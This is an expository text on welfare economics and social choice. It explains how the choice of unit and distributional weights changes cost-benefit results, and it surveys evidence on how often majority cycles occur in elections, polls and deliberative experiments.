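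But a common unit only lets a planner consistently treat gains as amounts of the same thing, like sums of money. Their result does not show that one unit of gain is equally important to everyone, and Caradonna and Raines do not claim that comparable utilities measure how people feel. When several units are valid, someone has to choose between them on other grounds, and that choice may decide who wins. The planner has also agreed in advance to compare only gains, so a person who thinks the worst off should come first can accept the whole theory of units and still reject adding up the gains.

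A rough comparison may be enough for a particular decision. Pivato argues that even if nobody can precisely compare two people in similar circumstances, someone healthy and safe is uncontroversially better off than someone dying of haemorrhagic fever. He proves that such crude comparisons can rule out many options that unanimity leaves open, and suggests that they are all a government needs to decide whether to pay for disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions. In the example, a planner can add up the utilities and choose X without knowing Cal's exact weight if the planner is sure that Ana and Ben have equal stakes and that Cal has less than twice as much at stake as either of them.

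## The same costs and benefits added up in different units

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to build a road or limit pollution. An analyst estimates how much each person would pay for the project's benefits, or would want as compensation for its harms, and adds up the amounts. If the total is positive, the project passes. Adding up the amounts without weighting them assumes that a euro is equally important to everyone, and measuring the same costs and benefits in a unit other than money can change the result.

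Suppose a project would protect 10 hectares of forest and cost Ann and Bo €100 each. Ann would pay €20 to protect each hectare, and Bo would pay €2. Losing €100 is therefore as bad for Ann as losing 5 hectares, and as bad for Bo as losing 50.

| | Net gain in euros | Net gain in hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 200 − 100 = +100 | 10 − 5 = +5 |
| Bo | 20 − 100 = −80 | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Total | **+20** | **−35** |

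Both columns describe the same preferences. Ann gains and Bo loses in either unit, but the project passes in euros and fails in hectares. The result depends on the unit whenever the project costs each of them between about €36 and €110. Below that range it would pass in both units, and above it, it would fail in both.

The euro total also does not show the conflict. It would still be +20 if Ann and Bo both valued a hectare at €11, but then each would gain €10.

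### Whom money favours

A person's net gain in euros is their net gain in hectares times what they would pay per hectare. Switching from hectares to euros therefore multiplies Ann's figure by 20 and Bo's by only 2. Brekke concluded in *Do Cost-Benefit Analyses favour Environmentalists?* (1993), and again in a 1997 journal article, that measuring in money generally favours the people who value money least relative to the alternative unit. Someone who cares little about a euro needs many euros to express a gain or a loss, and so has a large effect on the total.

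In Brekke's most extreme example, a project costs everyone one unit of money and improves the environment by one unit. Environmentalists would pay 100 units of money for the improvement, and materialists would pay a hundredth of a unit. The project passes if costs and benefits are added up in money, even when only 1 per cent of the population are environmentalists, but it fails if they are added up in environmental units, even when 99 per cent are.

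Measuring in money can also count against the project if environmentalists are the ones who lose. If Ann had to pay €230 and Bo nothing, Ann would lose €30 and Bo would gain €20, so the project would fail in euros. In hectares, Ann would lose 1.5 and Bo would gain 10, so it would pass. Brekke proved that money is the easier test when people's shares of the cost rise less than in proportion to what they would pay for the environment, and the harder test when they rise more than in proportion. If the shares are exactly proportional, the result is the same in both units.

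The problem largely disappears for goods that everyone can buy freely. People buy more of a good until another unit is worth no more to them than its price, so they all end up placing the same money value on one more unit. But Ann and Bo can't each choose how much public forest to have, and people can trade their health only to a limited extent.

Hammitt (2020), in *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis*, gives a health example that works with these invented numbers. Two groups would each bear $80,000 in costs under either policy A or policy B. Policy A gives the first group three years of life, and policy B gives the second group two. The first group would pay $40,000 for a year of life, and the second, which is richer, would pay $100,000.

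| | Total in dollars | Total in years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 120,000 − 160,000 = −40,000 | 3 − 2 − 0.8 = **+0.2** |
| Policy B | 200,000 − 160,000 = **+40,000** | 2 − 2 − 0.8 = −0.8 |

The policy that passes in one unit fails in the other. Health agencies often combine the two units in cost-effectiveness analysis, which counts a year of life equally whoever gains it and a dollar equally whoever pays it. A is better by that standard because it provides more years of life for the same money.

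### The case for counting in money

The usual defence of money is the compensation test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. If the total in money is positive, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. For example, Ann could pay €90 of Bo's share, and both would gain €10. The total in hectares has no such meaning, because nobody can transfer part of a public forest's benefit from Bo to Ann. Hammitt considers money the better unit for anyone who relies on this test.

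But the test requires only that compensation be possible. If Ann doesn't pay, Bo loses €80. If she does, the project passes in hectares too, because Ann gains half a hectare and Bo gains five. So the choice of unit changes the result only when the losers aren't compensated.

Economists often describe the project as a question of efficiency and the compensation as a separate question of distribution. Ellerman (2014), in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor–Hicks efficiency–equity analysis*, objects that this division depends on the unit used to measure costs and benefits. In his example, taken from a textbook by David Friedman, Mary values an apple at 50 cents, John values it at a dollar, and she sells it to him for 75 cents.

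| | Effect on the total in money | Effect on the total in apples |
|---|---|---|
| Mary gives John the apple | +50 cents | 0 |
| John gives Mary 75 cents | 0 | +¾ apple |

In money, moving the apple creates value and the payment merely redistributes it. In apples, the payment creates value and moving the apple merely redistributes it, because 75 cents is worth one and a half apples to Mary but only three-quarters of an apple to John. A transfer of the numeraire, the good used as the unit, always appears neutral because everyone values one unit of it at one unit. Ellerman concludes that economists can recommend only the whole exchange on grounds of efficiency, because both people prefer it in any unit. The example is a good argument against approving half of a bargain by itself, but it doesn't show that apples are as practical as money for compensation.

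A second defence leaves distribution to the tax system. Louis Kaplow and others argue that a government can combine a project with a tax change that leaves every income group as well off as before. If the project's total in money is positive, the government has revenue left over, which it can use to make everyone better off. This could work if Ann were much richer than Bo, because the government could charge people with Ann's income €190 and people with Bo's income €10. If they have the same income, an income tax can't charge them different amounts. Brekke adds that people have little reason to reveal how much they value the forest once their answer affects what they pay.

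Others hope that gains and losses will even out over many projects. Brekke replies that this argument would support any unit equally well. Also, if each project favours environmentalists, a long series of projects will too.

Counting in hectares can also be justified. Suppose people benefit equally from the forest and differ only in income, so that Ann would pay more because she has more money. Brekke proved that a utilitarian should then count in hectares, provided that each person's utility is the sum of a function of income and a function of the environment, and that both functions are the same for everyone. If incomes are equal but some people live closer to the forest, it can be better to count in money. The best unit therefore depends on why people would pay different amounts, which cannot be inferred from the amounts alone.

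### Replacing the unit with weights

The *Journal of Public Economics* published two replies to Brekke. Johansson (1998), in *Does the choice of numeraire matter in cost-benefit analysis?*, argued that the result of a properly conducted analysis does not depend on the numeraire. Drèze (1998), in *Distribution matters in cost-benefit analysis*, accepted that unweighted sums depend on it. He took this as one more reason not to use them and saw no plausible alternative to distributional weights.

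Weights remove the dependence on the unit because they change with it. Suppose a planner judges that a euro matters three times as much to Bo as to Ann. In euros, the weighted total of Ann's gain and Bo's loss is 1 × 100 − 3 × 80 = −140. A hectare is worth €20 to Ann and €2 to Bo, so the weights for hectares are 20 × 1 = 20 for Ann and 2 × 3 = 6 for Bo. The weighted total in hectares is 20 × 5 − 6 × 40, which is also −140.

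The planner still has to choose the weights. The project passes if Bo's weight is less than 1.25 times Ann's and fails if it is more. Counting every euro equally gives Bo and Ann the same weight, so the project passes, while counting every hectare equally gives Bo 10 times Ann's weight, so it fails. Johansson conceded that choosing the weights is a formidable problem, since nobody can observe how much an extra euro for a particular person adds to social welfare.

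Brekke had already accepted in 1993 that choosing a unit amounts to choosing weights, and he called his result a special case of the fact that theory alone cannot determine those weights. He was arguing against the belief that equal weights in money are the natural starting point and that any correction would be small. The replies do not defend that belief, so the two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest.

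### Seven surveys recalculated

Brekke used data from a Norwegian survey about halving air pollution from cars to test how much the choice of unit matters. Respondents would pay 685 kroner on average, so the project would pass at any cost up to 685 kroner per person if costs and benefits were added up in money, but only up to 31 kroner per person if they were added up in environmental units.

Medin, Nyborg and Bateman (1998), in *The Assumption of Equal Marginal Utility of Income*, repeated the exercise with seven contingent valuation studies of outdoor recreation. Contingent valuation surveys ask people what they would pay for something without a market price. Five of the seven asked about preventing a loss and two about an improvement, and respondents could name any amount.

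For each of 18 samples, Medin and colleagues calculated the highest acceptable cost per person in two ways, first treating a unit of money as equally valuable to everyone and then treating a unit of the environment that way. They assumed that everyone would pay the same share and that the project was too small to change how people trade money against the environment. The ratio between the two limits is then

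(average amount people would pay) × (average of 1 ÷ the amount each would pay).

Ann and Bo would pay an average of €11 for a single hectare, and the average of 1/20 and 1/2 is 0.275, so the ratio is 11 × 0.275, or about 3. This matches the ratio of the €110 limit to the €36 limit. The ratio is 1 if everyone would pay the same amount and larger otherwise. With equal cost shares, a project is therefore easier to approve when values are added up in money, whenever people would pay different amounts.

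Respondents who would pay nothing are a problem for this formula. If their answers are taken literally, no amount of forest could make up for their share of the cost, so one such respondent would be enough to make the formula reject any project that cost anything. Five of the surveys also let people refuse to pay on principle, and some who refused may have cared about the environment but objected to putting a price on it. Medin and colleagues therefore tried several ways of handling these responses.

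| Treatment of zeros and refusals | Lowest ratio | Middle of the 18 samples | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each as 5% of the smallest positive amount | 23 | 99 | 22,434 |
| Leave them out | 1.8 | 3.7 | 307 |
| Also leave out the smallest positive amount | 1.7 | 2.8 | 226 |

The highest ratios depend heavily on a few tiny answers. In the sample with a ratio of 307, answers ranged from half a penny to £1,000. In another, with about 1,800 positive answers, leaving out the smallest one reduced the ratio from 11 to 5.9. It seems unwise to let a decision depend on whether someone wrote half a penny or five pence. Averages in money have a similar weakness, because a few huge answers can dominate them.

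The middle row is better evidence, though it leaves out everyone who would pay nothing, which removes many of a project's likely opponents. Even at the smallest ratios in that row, changing the unit nearly halves the acceptable cost. Whether this changes a decision depends on the actual cost. One project would have cost each household $43 to $65 a year, and the average household was willing to pay $111 to $132. In environmental units, the highest acceptable cost was $85 to $97 when the zeros and refusals were left out, so the project still passed. It fell to $1.30 when they were counted as tiny amounts, and the project failed.

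Medin and colleagues use environmental units to test an assumption that most analyses make without comment. They see no better justification for this assumption than for its alternative, but they do not recommend using environmental units.

### Approving a change and then its reversal

Unweighted sums have a second defect, which changing the unit cannot fix. *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* (Fleurbaey and Hammitt, 2024) shows that this defect can appear even when everyone has the same tastes. Suppose Eva and Finn both judge a job by multiplying its salary, in thousands of euros, by its weeks of holiday. Eva's job pays €30,000 with 8 weeks of holiday, so it scores 240. Finn's pays €80,000 with 4 weeks, so it scores 320. Their employer considers making them swap jobs.

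Eva would gain from the swap, since she could give up €20,000 of the new salary and be as well off as before (60 × 4 = 240). Finn would lose, and would need €10,000 in compensation to be as well off as before (40 × 8 = 320). Eva's gain exceeds Finn's loss by €10,000, so the swap passes. After the swap, each is in the other's old position, so swapping back also passes by €10,000. Both swaps therefore count as improvements, even though together they return Eva and Finn to where they started.

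The two amounts differ because Eva values the change starting from a job with 4 weeks of holiday, while Finn values it starting from a job with 8. By their shared standard, extra money is worth less when there are fewer weeks to enjoy it, so it takes more euros to offset the same difference between the jobs.

Measuring in weeks of holiday doesn't help. Eva could give up one week, but Finn would need about 2.7 extra weeks. The total is therefore negative for both the swap and its reversal, so each arrangement counts as worse than the other. In Fleurbaey and Hammitt's own example, the totals for both moves are positive in both units.

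An analyst could instead ask what gain or loss of money, without the swap, would be as good or as bad for each person as the swap. Eva's answer would be a gain of €10,000 and Finn's a loss of €20,000, so this test rejects the swap. It also rejects the reversal. Tibor Scitovsky suggested requiring a change to pass both tests. This prevents an immediate reversal, but Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that three changes in a row can each pass and still lead back to the start. This is possible because each change is valued from a different position, so the money values of the three changes need not add up to zero.

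Fixed weights don't solve the problem either. If the employer always counts Eva's euros three times, that blocks the reversal here, since Finn's gain of 20 is smaller than three times Eva's loss of 10. But suppose one job pays €30,000 with 12 weeks of holiday and the other €160,000 with 3. The person who moves to the better job would give up €40,000 for it, and the other would need €10,000 in compensation. If Eva moves up, the weighted total in thousands of euros is 3 × 40 − 10 = +110. If they then swap back, it is 40 − 3 × 10 = +10. Both moves pass again, and a larger fixed weight would fail for a more extreme pair of jobs.

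The weights have to change with people's circumstances. Fleurbaey and Hammitt derive them from a social welfare function, which ranks outcomes by everyone's level of well-being. For a small change, the function is roughly equivalent to adding up

(social value of a little more well-being for this person) × (well-being from an extra euro) × (the person's gain in euros).

If the employer adds up Eva's and Finn's scores, the first factor is 1 for both. The second is the number of weeks in the job each moves to, because an extra €1,000 raises the score by that number. In the first example, the weighted total for the swap is 4 × 20 − 8 × 10 = 0, because two people with identical tastes have exchanged places. The total for the reversal is also 0. If every decision in a sequence raises the value of the same function, the sequence cannot return to where it started.

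### What the weights commit a planner to

To be consistent, a planner has to make two value judgements. The first is which measure of well-being to use for comparing people, and the second is how much priority to give those who have less of it. Fleurbaey and Hammitt call giving them no priority one of the most controversial positions available, and deny that it is neutral.

Surveys of life satisfaction let people rate themselves, but they still require the first judgement because people may use the scale differently. Suppose Eva and Finn have the same tastes, but Eva rates her life at 6 with the worse job and 7 with the better one, while Finn's ratings are 7 and 9. The swap then reduces the total from 15 to 14 and makes the ratings equal. A planner who adds up ratings would oppose the swap, and one who cares enough about equality would support it, although Eva and Finn differ only in how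 they use the scale. How often people differ in this way is largely unknown.

Equivalent income is another measure, which fixes everything except income at a reference level. If the reference is 8 weeks of holiday, both Eva and Finn find the better job as good as an income of €40,000 with that holiday, and the worse one as good as €30,000. The swap is then neutral, as we would expect given their shared tastes. The planner still has to choose the reference level and the degree of priority.

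A social welfare function can accommodate very different moral views, including the views that people from disadvantaged backgrounds should get extra weight and that talented people deserve to keep part of what they earn, but not a view that judges policies by rights or procedures regardless of anyone's well-being. Fleurbaey and Hammitt propose that governments publish tables of weights for a range of moral assumptions and update them every few years. They think it is harder in practice to find out who bears a project's costs and who receives its benefits.

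### Two tax reforms

Even when analysts agree to measure costs and benefits in money, they may have to choose which prices to use. In an example from Caradonna and Raines, there are three households and two goods that each cost 1, and a government must tax one of the goods to raise a small amount of revenue.

| Household | Income | Share spent on good 1 | Share spent on good 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
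| First | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Third | 2 | 80% | 20% |

Reform A raises the price of good 1, and reform B raises the price of good 2. A standard way to measure the harm is to calculate how much income a household would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is after the reform. Caradonna and Raines use reference prices of 2 for good 1 and 1 for good 2. They compare the result with one measured in a common unit, an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes. The table gives the total loss per unit of revenue.

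| Measure | Loss from A | Loss from B | Better reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at current prices of 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Money at reference prices of 2 and 1 | 1.55 | **1.31** | B |
| Money at reference prices of 1 and 2 | **1.21** | 1.44 | A |
| Percentage of each household's consumption | **0.65** | 0.88 | A |

The second and fourth rows show Caradonna and Raines's comparison. With reference prices of 2 and 1, a 1 per cent loss for the third household counts three times as much as the same loss for the first, partly because the third household is richer and partly because it mostly buys good 1, which is expensive at those prices. Choosing by the money total therefore spares it the tax on good 1. Swapping the reference prices reverses the choice, even though the households are the same.

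Caradonna and Raines say that the money total that selects B is incoherent, because the three households' figures cannot all be in the same unit. A planner could still reject A, because adding percentages counts 1 per cent of a rich household's consumption the same as 1 per cent of a poor household's.

### What official guidance recommends

Most governments that use cost-benefit analysis count money equally no matter who gains or loses it, and leave decision-makers to consider distribution separately. According to Hammitt, the 2018 edition of the British Treasury's manual, the Green Book, recommends adding a weighted analysis to the unweighted one, with weights inversely proportional to income raised to the power of 1.3. A euro counts about 2.5 times as much for someone with half the typical income as for someone with the typical income, and about 0.4 times as much for someone with double.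 The exponent comes from research on how self-reported well-being varies with income, which relies on the kind of survey that Fleurbaey and Hammitt warn is not value-free.

Under this formula, the forest project would fail if Ann's income were more than about 19 per cent higher than Bo's. If their incomes were equal, their weights would be equal and the project would pass with a net benefit of €20. Income weights correct for differences in wealth, but they do not resolve Brekke's conflict between people with different tastes.

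Elsewhere, weights have had little practical effect. European Union guidance from 2015 mentions them as a method that "can be possibly used", and the World Bank adopted them in its internal guidance in 1980 but rarely applied them.

In the United States, the budget office uses Circular A-4 to tell agencies how to analyse regulations. In the 2003 version, the office asked them to describe distributional effects separately. A revision in November 2023 allowed agencies to add an analysis weighted by income, with an exponent of 1.4. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version.

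## How often majority cycles appear in ballots and polls

To find out how often majorities form a cycle, researchers have to look at the rankings people actually hold.

### What random rankings would predict

A common benchmark assumes that each voter picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways if there are no ties, and 12 of these (5.6 per cent) produce a cycle like the town council's. Cycles become somewhat more likely with more voters and much more likely with more options. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) gives the chance that a very large electorate has a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one in pairwise majority votes. The table uses these figures to give the chance that there is none.

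| Options | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Condorcet winner | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.1% | 36.9% | 48.9% |

With three options and no ties, there is no Condorcet winner exactly when there is a cycle. Two of the eight possible outcomes of the three pairwise votes are cycles, but cycles occur less than 25 per cent of the time because each voter's own ranking is transitive. If A beats B, many voters probably rank A highly, so A is likely to beat C as well.

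The model is a poor guide to real electorates because it assumes that voters don't lean in any direction. In a large electorate, even a slight lean decides the result. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance of preferring A to B, B still wins about 42 per cent of the time among 101 voters, but almost never among 100,001. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) note in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* that if voters lean towards one shared ranking, the probability that its top option is the Condorcet winner approaches 100 per cent as the electorate grows.

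A slight lean toward some rankings can also make cycles more common. Suppose 17 per cent of a population hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and slightly fewer hold each of the other three. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by about 50.3 to 49.7 per cent, and a million voters drawn at random from this population will almost certainly produce a cycle. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, proved that some distributions make a Condorcet winner much less likely than when all rankings are equally likely, which some theorists had thought was the worst case.

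Early evidence from real votes was patchy. William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley summarised 37 empirical studies in 2011 and concluded that a majority cycle "probably is not a widespread phenomenon", according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015). In a 2014 review, Adrian Van Deemen still considered the matter unsettled, mainly because reliable data were lacking. The studies available by then covered 265 elections and reported 25 cycles, or 9.4 per cent. That rate is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election if it contains a cycle.

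### Surveys in 59 countries

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used far more data, drawn from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems. In this programme, research teams ask representative samples the same questions after national elections. The data cover 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries from 1996 to 2021, with 424,413 respondents.

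These respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like, and Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings. Someone who gives party A a 7, B a 9 and C a 6 ranks them B, A, C. Equal ratings count as a tie, and a party without a rating goes below all those the respondent rated. In German data that included both ratings and rankings, the two agreed closely.

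Barbaro and Kurella then counted how many respondents preferred each party in every pair of parties in an election. All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner. Among the presidential elections they found one cycle, in Peru in 2011. They also checked every set of three options, including those further down the ranking, and found a cycle in five of the 8,099 sets. Random strict rankings would have produced about 700 cycles.

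A survey of about 1,700 people can show a cycle that doesn't exist in the electorate, or miss one that does. To allow for this, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples for each election by picking respondents at random from the original sample, allowing repeats. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, none of the 10,000 samples had a cycle. In a separate test, they added a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating. This breaks ties, which tend to hide cycles, and can reverse a preference based on a one-point difference. In all but four elections, cycles appeared in no more than 5 per cent of these altered samples.

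The Peruvian cycle appeared in only about 26 per cent of the 10,000 new samples. When Barbaro and Kurella weighted respondents to correct for voter groups under-represented in the survey, it appeared in none of them, and Alejandro Toledo beat every rival in 96.7 per cent. The published article reports no robust evidence of a cycle in any of the 253 elections, though their January 2025 working paper had still counted Peru as the one exception.

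Finding no robust evidence of a cycle is weaker than finding that there was no cycle. The working paper's test rejects the original sample's result if more than 5 per cent of the new samples contradict it. This test rejects Peru's cycle, but it also rejects the absence of a cycle in Iceland's 2003 election, where about 11 per cent of the new samples had one. (The share fell to 2 per cent when random numbers broke the ties.) Weighting also raised the share to 11.4 per cent in Croatia's 2007 election, and weights exist for only some of the surveys. A handful of elections therefore remain doubtful, but the result is clear for the great majority.

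The data also omit the two national elections in which earlier researchers had found a likely cycle. One was Denmark's 1994 election, which took place before the surveys began. The other was the 2016 US presidential election. Barbaro and Kurella had to leave out most US presidential elections because respondents had rated only two candidates.

### Why close results did not become cycles

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the rarity of cycles to the fact that relatively few people rank the middle party last. Strict single-peakedness, where every voter's ranking fits one line, is not the reason, because almost every possible ranking turns up in surveys of this size.

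The closest contest was in the 2017 Dutch sample, where the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks. If the first two results had both gone the other way, the three parties would have formed a cycle.

Under the random-ranking model, such narrow margins would make cycles much more likely, as *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows for elections in which every contest is nearly tied. With three options, the eight possible combinations of pairwise results are then about equally likely, and two of them are cycles, so the chance of a cycle rises from 9 to 25 per cent.

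But the Dutch rankings were not random. Only 50 of the 938 respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third, which is the ranking that pushes both results towards a cycle. Someone who ranks GroenLinks first, D66 second and the VVD third helps GroenLinks against the VVD, but also helps D66 against the VVD. Resampling could easily reverse one of the two results, but would seldom reverse both at once.

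Even so, opinion usually had more than one dimension. Barbaro and Kurella's statistical analysis of the ratings found three dimensions in 49 per cent of elections and two in another 34 per cent. This does not contradict McKelvey's theorem about cycles in several dimensions, because the theorem concerns all the positions a party could take, while the respondents compared only a few existing parties. A Condorcet winner among those parties might still lose to a platform that no party offered.

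### Elections with ranked ballots

With ranked ballots, researchers don't have to infer rankings from ratings. In 2024 and 2025 the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy analysed about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections, in what it believes is the largest study of its kind. About 2,000 were political elections in the United States, Australia and Scotland. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfers those ballots to the next candidate on each, and repeats until someone has a majority. In most of the elections, it picked the same winner as methods designed to elect a Condorcet winner.

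In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted how often there was no Condorcet winner in elections in the same three countries and in polls on a free internet voting service.

| Source | Elections or polls | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 0 |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

The internet polls with a Condorcet winner had on average 33 voters and nine options, compared with about 70,000 voters and five candidates in the American elections. Ties are common in small groups, so some polls without a winner will have had a tie rather than a cycle. But cycles were also less common in larger polls. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found them in 17 per cent of polls with at least 10 votes and in 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300, which suggests that a cycle is more likely in a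 committee than in a city.

Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, found that 41.8 per cent of voters in 430 elections had marked only a first choice. These ballots do not show how the voters would order the remaining candidates, so complete ballots might have revealed more cycles or fewer.

### The Minneapolis cycle

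One of the two American exceptions is the 2021 city council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis. McCune and McCune had examined more than 200 American elections without finding another majority cycle (*The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, 2021). Yusra Arab, Cam Gordon and Robin Worlobah remained after the two weakest of the five candidates were eliminated.

| Winner | Loser | Votes | Margin |
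|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | Gordon | 4,324 to 4,098 | 226 |
| Gordon | Worlobah | 3,708 to 3,635 | 73 |
| Worlobah | Arab | 4,056 to 4,037 | 19 |

Todd and Volić give margins of 225, 73 and 15. Gordon had the fewest first choices of the three, so instant-runoff voting eliminated him, and Worlobah then beat Arab for the seat. Arab would have won under the Borda count. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) notes that Worlobah comes last of the three if first and second choices count equally.

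This electorate looked unusually like the random-ranking model. Among voters who ranked at least two of the three candidates in the cycle, each of the six possible rankings had between 756 and 1,299 supporters. If ten people who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked them the other way round, Arab would have beaten both rivals and there would have been no cycle. The city let voters rank only three of the five candidates, and *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) suggests that the cycle might have disappeared if they could have ranked all five.

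The second American case, a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, had only three candidates, so that objection does not apply to it. By Todd and Volić's count, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

### Choices that elections don't cover

Parties and candidates are a selected set of options, because people tend to stand for office where they expect support, and parties that attract nobody usually disappear before they can be included in a survey. Elections also offer few options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites a simulation by Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig with 15 voters, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three options but only 59 per cent with 50. Evidence about parties may therefore be a poor guide to long, unfiltered lists, such as all the budgets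 a town could adopt or all the responses a language model could give.

Ratings may also create some of the order found in the surveys. Anyone who gives each party a number supplies a complete and transitive ranking, even if they consider two of the parties incomparable. If they give those two the same number, the data record a tie.

Majority cycles are unavoidable when a group divides money and each member cares only about their own share.

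| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Cal | Who prefers it to the proposal above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 0 | |
| Second | 60 | 0 | 40 | Ana and Cal |
| Third | 0 | 45 | 55 | Ben and Cal |
| First again | 50 | 50 | 0 | Ana and Ben |

A majority can overturn any division, because at least one member always has money that the other two could share. Real groups may avoid this through norms of fairness or lasting alliances, but surveys about parties cannot measure how often they do.

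Parliaments, which often vote on several versions of a bill, have produced some of the best-known suspected cycles. Harrison-Trainor lists William Riker's argument that amendments to an American farm spending bill formed a cycle in 1953, as well as cases from Sweden and Norway. Unlike voters, legislators can add an amendment to create a cycle. Legislators' full rankings are rarely recorded, so researchers usually have to reconstruct them from a few votes. Nobody has a count of parliamentary decisions comparable to the one for elections.

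### A losing candidate who changed the winner

Even without a cycle, an election can violate independence. In 2009, Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by instant-runoff voting. The table shows McCune and McCune's figures for the three leading candidates after votes from the others were transferred.

| First choice | Voters | Next: Kiss | Next: Montroll | Next: Wright | No next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
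| Bob Kiss | 2,982 | | 2,043 | 371 | 568 |
| Andy Montroll | 2,554 | 1,332 | | 767 | 455 |
| Kurt Wright | 3,297 | 495 | 1,513 | | 1,289 |

Montroll had the fewest first choices and was eliminated, and Kiss then beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. If Wright had not stood and everyone had kept the same order for the other two, Montroll would have gained 1,513 of Wright's supporters and Kiss 495, so Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477. Burlington's voters repealed the system the following year, then brought it back for council elections in 2021.

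There was no cycle here. Montroll would also have beaten Wright, by 4,597 to 3,668, so a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner would have elected Montroll whether or not Wright stood. The problem was the rule, not the voters' preferences. But in Minneapolis, changing the rule would not have helped. Whichever of the three candidates won, one of the others would have beaten that candidate in a two-way majority vote, so the third candidate's presence would have changed the winner.

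Cases like Burlington's are uncommon under instant-runoff voting. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) reports that the largest earlier study of such spoilers in American ranked-choice elections found two in 170. Calia and colleagues applied several voting rules to the ballots of 521 single-winner elections, 99 per cent of which had a Condorcet winner. In those elections, instant-runoff voting chose someone else 1.6 per cent of the time, the Borda count 5.2 per cent, and a count of first choices alone 8.7 per cent. Each such outcome violates independence, because the Condorcet winner would have beaten the elected candidate under the same rule if no one else had run.

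The last figure assumes that voters limited to one candidate would choose their favourite, though some would vote tactically. In Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, which asked people what they thought of the candidates rather than how they would vote, the Condorcet winner came first in 79 per cent of the presidential elections.

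## Experiments on discussion and compromise

Majority cycles are rare in large elections, possibly because people discuss politics before they vote. Some supporters of deliberative democracy hoped that rational discussion would make preferences unanimous, leaving nothing to aggregate, but a group of any size cannot achieve this. A more modest hope is that discussion produces what Christian List calls meta-agreement, in which people agree on what an issue is about but not on the answer.

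*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the process with a choice between energy sources. Participants first notice that the options trade cost against cleanliness. They then learn where each option falls. Coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and natural gas is in between. Finally, each person picks a favourite and ranks the other options by their distance from it. Someone who cares most about the environment ranks them wind, gas, coal, while someone who cares most about cost ranks them coal, gas, wind. If everyone does this, the profile is single-peaked, and by Black's theorem majority rule is consistent.

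### Before and after a weekend of discussion

List and colleagues tested the idea with data from nine Deliberative Polls, a format associated with the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers interview a random sample of the public about an issue, send out balanced briefing materials, and bring together those willing to spend a weekend on it. Participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question panels of experts, and then answer the original questions again.

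In the nine polls, participants ranked three to five options on 13 issues. Most were about electricity in Texas. The others were about Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, and two local questions in New Haven, Connecticut: how much passenger service the airport should have, and whether towns should share property-tax revenue.

For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and recorded the share it fitted. A share of 100 per cent means that the profile is single-peaked. If nobody ties any options, some line always fits at least two-thirds of rankings over three options and at least a third over four. The table gives average shares, grouped by how much public attention the issues had received before the poll.

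| Earlier attention | Issues | Share before | Share after | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | 63% | +21 points | +13 points |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | 42% | +13 points | +10 points |
| High | 3 | 75% | 74% | +8 points | −11 points |

The last two columns split participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly after the weekend, and leave out three Texas polls that had too few such questions.

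Growing consensus does not explain the increase, because participants' first choices became more scattered on nine of the 13 issues. At one Texas utility, the chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same favourite policy fell from 54 to 28 per cent, while the share fitting a common line rose from 37 to 50 per cent. Whether discussion generally draws opinions together is a separate, disputed question. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites studies in which discussion reduced polarisation and others in which discussion increased it, depending on who took part and how.

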